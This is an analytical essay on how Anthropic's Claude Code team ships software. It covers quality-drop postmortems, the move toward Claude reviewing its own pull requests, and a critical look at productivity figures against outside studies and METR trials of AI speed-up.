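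The other two changes were deliberate, but the team misjudged their effects. The instruction to be brief had been tested internally for several weeks, and the 3% loss appeared only when the team ran a wider set of tests. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. It also promised broad tests for every change to the system prompt and a slower, gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable, giving up some speed on some of its riskiest changes.

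Users had noticed the problem well before Anthropic could reproduce it. Several told Fortune (2026) or posted online that they had cancelled subscriptions, and an executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Willison (2026) observed that the complaints were well founded, though the models themselves were not the cause. LeadDev argued that an explanation weeks later is not enough and that developers need to know about a problem while it is happening.

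Anthropic had published another postmortem in September 2025, about a week before Orosz's article. Willison (2025) quotes its finding that three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse at times in August and early September. The bugs were in how Anthropic ran the model, so they are weak evidence of how the Claude Code team releases software. But The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that they too went unnoticed inside the company for too long.

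### Fewer human reviewers

In March 2026 Cherny said that a person must approve each change "at least for now". By July, Wu told Willison, Claude alone was reviewing many changes to the outer layers of Claude Code, though named engineers, called code owners, still reviewed every change to its core. The team made this shift over more than six months, dropping human review for particular files once the automated reviewer seemed to be catching every issue in them. When a bug causes an incident, the team adds the pull request responsible to a set of tests for the automated reviewer.

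Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the system as it stood in October. A classifier rates the risk of each pull request and sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two. Some parts of the code, including billing and the automatic updater, always need human review. After merging, a change usually goes to staff first, behind a feature flag, and then to the public in stages. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one human, who can be the author.

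From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. This is a good result, but the total number of reverts may not have fallen. If the number of pull requests exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would revert 20% more pull requests than before. The share also leaves out faults that engineers fix with a further change instead of a revert.

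Wang notes that code review also helps a team understand its own code. This purpose is harder to automate. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. By November, an agent was also commonly doing the work that follows a review. According to Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026), an author may come back to find that the agent has already fixed a problem a reviewer raised.

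The developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every automated reviewer in this system is Claude, so they may all miss the same things. He looked at 51 cases in his own work in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug. The sample is rough, since one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, some of the bugs may have appeared between the two reviews, and Claude judged which findings were real. Still, the objection is strong, and adding another company's model would be a cheap precaution. In Anthropic's test after the April failures, a newer Claude caught what an older one had missed, but this answers the objection only in part because the newer reviewer was also Claude.

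### Can other teams work this way?

The day after Orosz's article came out, Luca Rossi argued in *Shipping like Claude Code* that not every team can ship this way, at least not yet. An engineer can ship five things a day only if they rarely have to wait for anyone else. In most companies they do have to wait, because one engineer can't build the whole feature or can't work out what it should be. Rossi thinks the second problem is harder to solve, because engineers would need constant contact with users and their problems. The Claude Code team already has that contact, since its members are users themselves. A terminal tool also needs very little visual design, and engineers understand the design it does need.

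He does think anyone can copy the team's quality checks, including automated tests and a first review by AI.

Cherny's career supports Rossi's point about users with an example of a problem that engineers could not have found by prototyping among themselves. Around 2011 he worked at a start-up that made software to help doctors follow a hospital's treatment rules, and hardly anyone used it. He followed doctors around a hospital for a couple of days. They had about five minutes between patients and spent most of that time walking to a computer and waiting for it to start.

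The best reply to Rossi is Cowork, Anthropic's agent for people who don't write code. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that a handful of people built it with Claude Code in about ten days, and that it caught on faster than Claude Code had. But the team had a head start, because it reused the Claude desktop app and the agent behind Claude Code and had already spent months looking for the right product. It could also watch colleagues in finance and sales use Claude Code every day. Cowork's builders and users were different people, but they worked at the same company. A team making software for hospitals would have to find its users, as Cherny did.

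## What the output figures measure

The headline figure in Orosz's article covers Anthropic's engineers in general, not just the dozen or so who build Claude Code. Orosz reports that PR throughput, the number of pull requests engineers merge in a given time, rose by 67% while the engineering team doubled, and he credits Claude Code for the rise.

How impressive the 67% increase is depends on whether it refers to throughput per engineer or the team's total. Suppose a team of 100 engineers merges 100 pull requests a day, then grows to 200 engineers. If throughput per engineer rises by 67%, each engineer merges 1.67 a day and the team merges 334. If the total rises by 67%, the team merges 167, and the average engineer merges about a sixth fewer than before.

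Orosz's wording implies that the figure is per engineer, because he remarks that the average would normally have dropped. Anthropic defines it the same way. In a study of how AI had changed its staff's work, Anthropic (2025) described a 67% increase in merged pull requests per engineer per day when it adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation. Anthropic's *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione*, which announces a feature that lets customers track their own pull requests, uses the same definition. Neither source gives start and end dates, so it is unclear how long the rise took.

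### Did Claude Code cause the rise?

Orosz reasonably argues that Claude Code increased the number of pull requests per engineer. When a team doubles quickly, that number usually falls, because experienced engineers spend time training newcomers, who have to learn the code. At Anthropic it still rose by 67%, at about the time the whole engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. If hiring was holding the average down, the tool's real effect could be larger than 67%.

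Anthropic had no comparison group of similar engineers working without Claude Code. Claude's models improved in the same months, and engineers could have used the better models through other coding tools. Hiring also changed which engineers were in the average. The new hires may have been more used to AI, or may have joined new projects where it is easier to get a change merged.

Pull requests vary in size, so an engineer who splits one change into three pull requests triples the count without doing more work. Orosz calls the metric imperfect but thinks it gives a sense of the pace of iteration, and he notes that companies such as GitHub and Dropbox measure it. Anthropic calls pull requests an incomplete measure but a close proxy for shipping features and fixing bugs.

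Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers offers weak support for the 67% figure. On average, respondents thought Claude made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier, and Anthropic says this roughly corroborates the figure. But the answers were not anonymous, people with strong views on Claude were probably more likely to reply, and Anthropic points to a trial in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them.

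The survey is more useful on what the extra work was. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that 27% of that work would not have happened without it. That is about a sixth of everything they did. Their examples include interactive dashboards, documentation and small fixes that nobody had got round to. This work is worthwhile, but it had not seemed worth an engineer's time before, so the average extra pull request was probably less valuable than the average old one.

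### How much of the code Claude writes

Cherny and his colleagues also quote the share of code that Claude writes, which is a different measure from throughput. The figures come from several occasions and cover different bodies of code. Cherny gave the earliest in the Latent Space interview *Claude Code*. In a December 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), he gave a figure for his own work over the previous thirty days. He gave one for the whole company on The Pragmatic Engineer in March 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a similar one that June.

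| Date | Speaker | Code counted | Share written by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cherny | Claude Code | about 80% |
| December 2025 | Cherny | his own code, over thirty days | 100% |
| March 2026 | Cherny | all of Anthropic, on average | about 80% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | code merged into its codebase | more than 80% |
| June 2026 | Claude Code team | Claude Code | 100% |

Wolff put the share for Claude Code at about 90% in his conference talk. Of the two figures of about 80%, ten months apart, one is for a single program and the other is for a whole company, so they do not mean that progress stopped. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code.

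"Written by Claude" means that Claude produced the text of the code. A person may still have chosen the task, described it, rejected earlier attempts and reviewed the result. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Claude was needing less help by then, though, as the average number of human turns in a Claude Code session had fallen from 6.2 in February 2025 to 4.1 in August.

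According to Willison, by July 2026 Claude Tag, which lets staff give Claude work in their Slack conversations, was merging 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests. That figure counts pull requests rather than lines of code, and covers only that team's product work.

These shares measure how much of the code AI wrote, not how much faster the work got done. If an engineer used to write a function in an hour and now spends an hour explaining it to Claude and checking the result, the AI-written share has gone from 0% to 100%, but the engineer has saved no time.

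### From 67% to eightfold

The claims about output grew quickly after Orosz's article. In a summary, ZenML, a company that makes machine-learning software, says productivity rose 70% per head while the team doubled, and 150% in "total" since launch. These figures cannot both describe the same period, because twice as many people each doing 70% more would raise the total by 240%. In May 2026 Cherny put the gain at about 250% per engineer, which means three and a half times the earlier output if he was describing an increase.

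In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. The figure also counts lines rather than pull requests, so it would be a mistake to plot 67%, 250% and eightfold as a single trend.

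Cherny's December figures show the problem with measuring output in lines of code. He merged 259 pull requests in thirty days, adding 40,000 lines and removing 38,000. Counting only added lines gives 40,000, although the code grew by just 2,000. Replacing old code can be very useful, but you can't tell from either number whether it was here.

Anthropic's staff estimated a smaller increase than eightfold. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

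The results of the work are better evidence than the volume of output. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that a human would have needed four years. The drop in errors is a real improvement even if that guess is wrong, though Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned someone to the problem for that long.

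### A company that set out to double its pull requests

The best outside comparison for the 67% comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at another software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Claude Code soon became the main tool.

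Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The increase was even larger among developers who were there throughout, so hiring does not explain it.

To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company at once. The gain shrank to 1.46 times, which they take as their main estimate. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that those methods understate a gain that keeps growing as people use the tools more.

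If Anthropic's 67% shrank in the same proportion as the main estimate, about 30% would be left. That figure is only illustrative, but it gives an idea of how much of a raw rise can come from other causes.

The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same, but the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The steady rate of reversals is only partly reassuring, because people have to notice a fault before they reverse the change.

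Conditions at the company also favoured gains from AI, since it set no limit on spending on AI tools. Adopting AI raised throughput by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has little old code, so an older company should not expect to match its results.

### More code than software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools affect software releases as well as the amount of code written. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number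 of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

For agents that work alongside the programmer, such as Claude Code, the effects were 741% more lines (a little over eight times as many), 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. The first two are close to Anthropic's figures of an eightfold rise in lines and a 67% rise in pull requests. The match is partly luck, because Anthropic's two figures come from different years. But it shows that the same programmers can have both increases while their releases rise by a fifth.

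Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and release it. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. With equal weights on the two, the formula for one stage is:

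output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output to about 1.21, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an illustration, but output has a ceiling with any weights. In MIT Sloan's account of the research, Demirer advises companies to look at where people spend too much of their time. The Claude Code team did something like this when it automated much of its code review.

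But counting releases also has weaknesses. Claude Code already had a new public version almost every day in 2025, so its release count could hardly show a large gain. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use.

The researchers also looked at consumer apps. New apps had become more common on three of four marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown on any of them. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people need longer to find them, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

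### Trials that assign AI at random

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so the tools of early 2025 probably slowed these developers down.

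METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they do not trust its results. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

The real gain was probably larger, according to METR (2026), because more developers now refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, which would also be a problem in any study of the Claude Code team.

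METR has since tried other methods. In its May survey (METR, 2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates suggested that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far developers had misjudged their speed before.

The latest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to give up AI. They had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered one well-defined task and compared two models rather than AI with no AI. Even so, a gain that large between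 two models released in the same year makes the 2025 slowdown a poor guide to current tools.

### Faster coding and faster AI progress

For an AI company, the most important output is better models. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress in AI. According to Decrypt, the lab's internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But the lab's view may be changing. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

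METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code, but model progress also depends on computing power and good ideas, which may be why it sped up much less.

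The estimate of a doubling is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but that claim is broader than the evidence, much of which concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.
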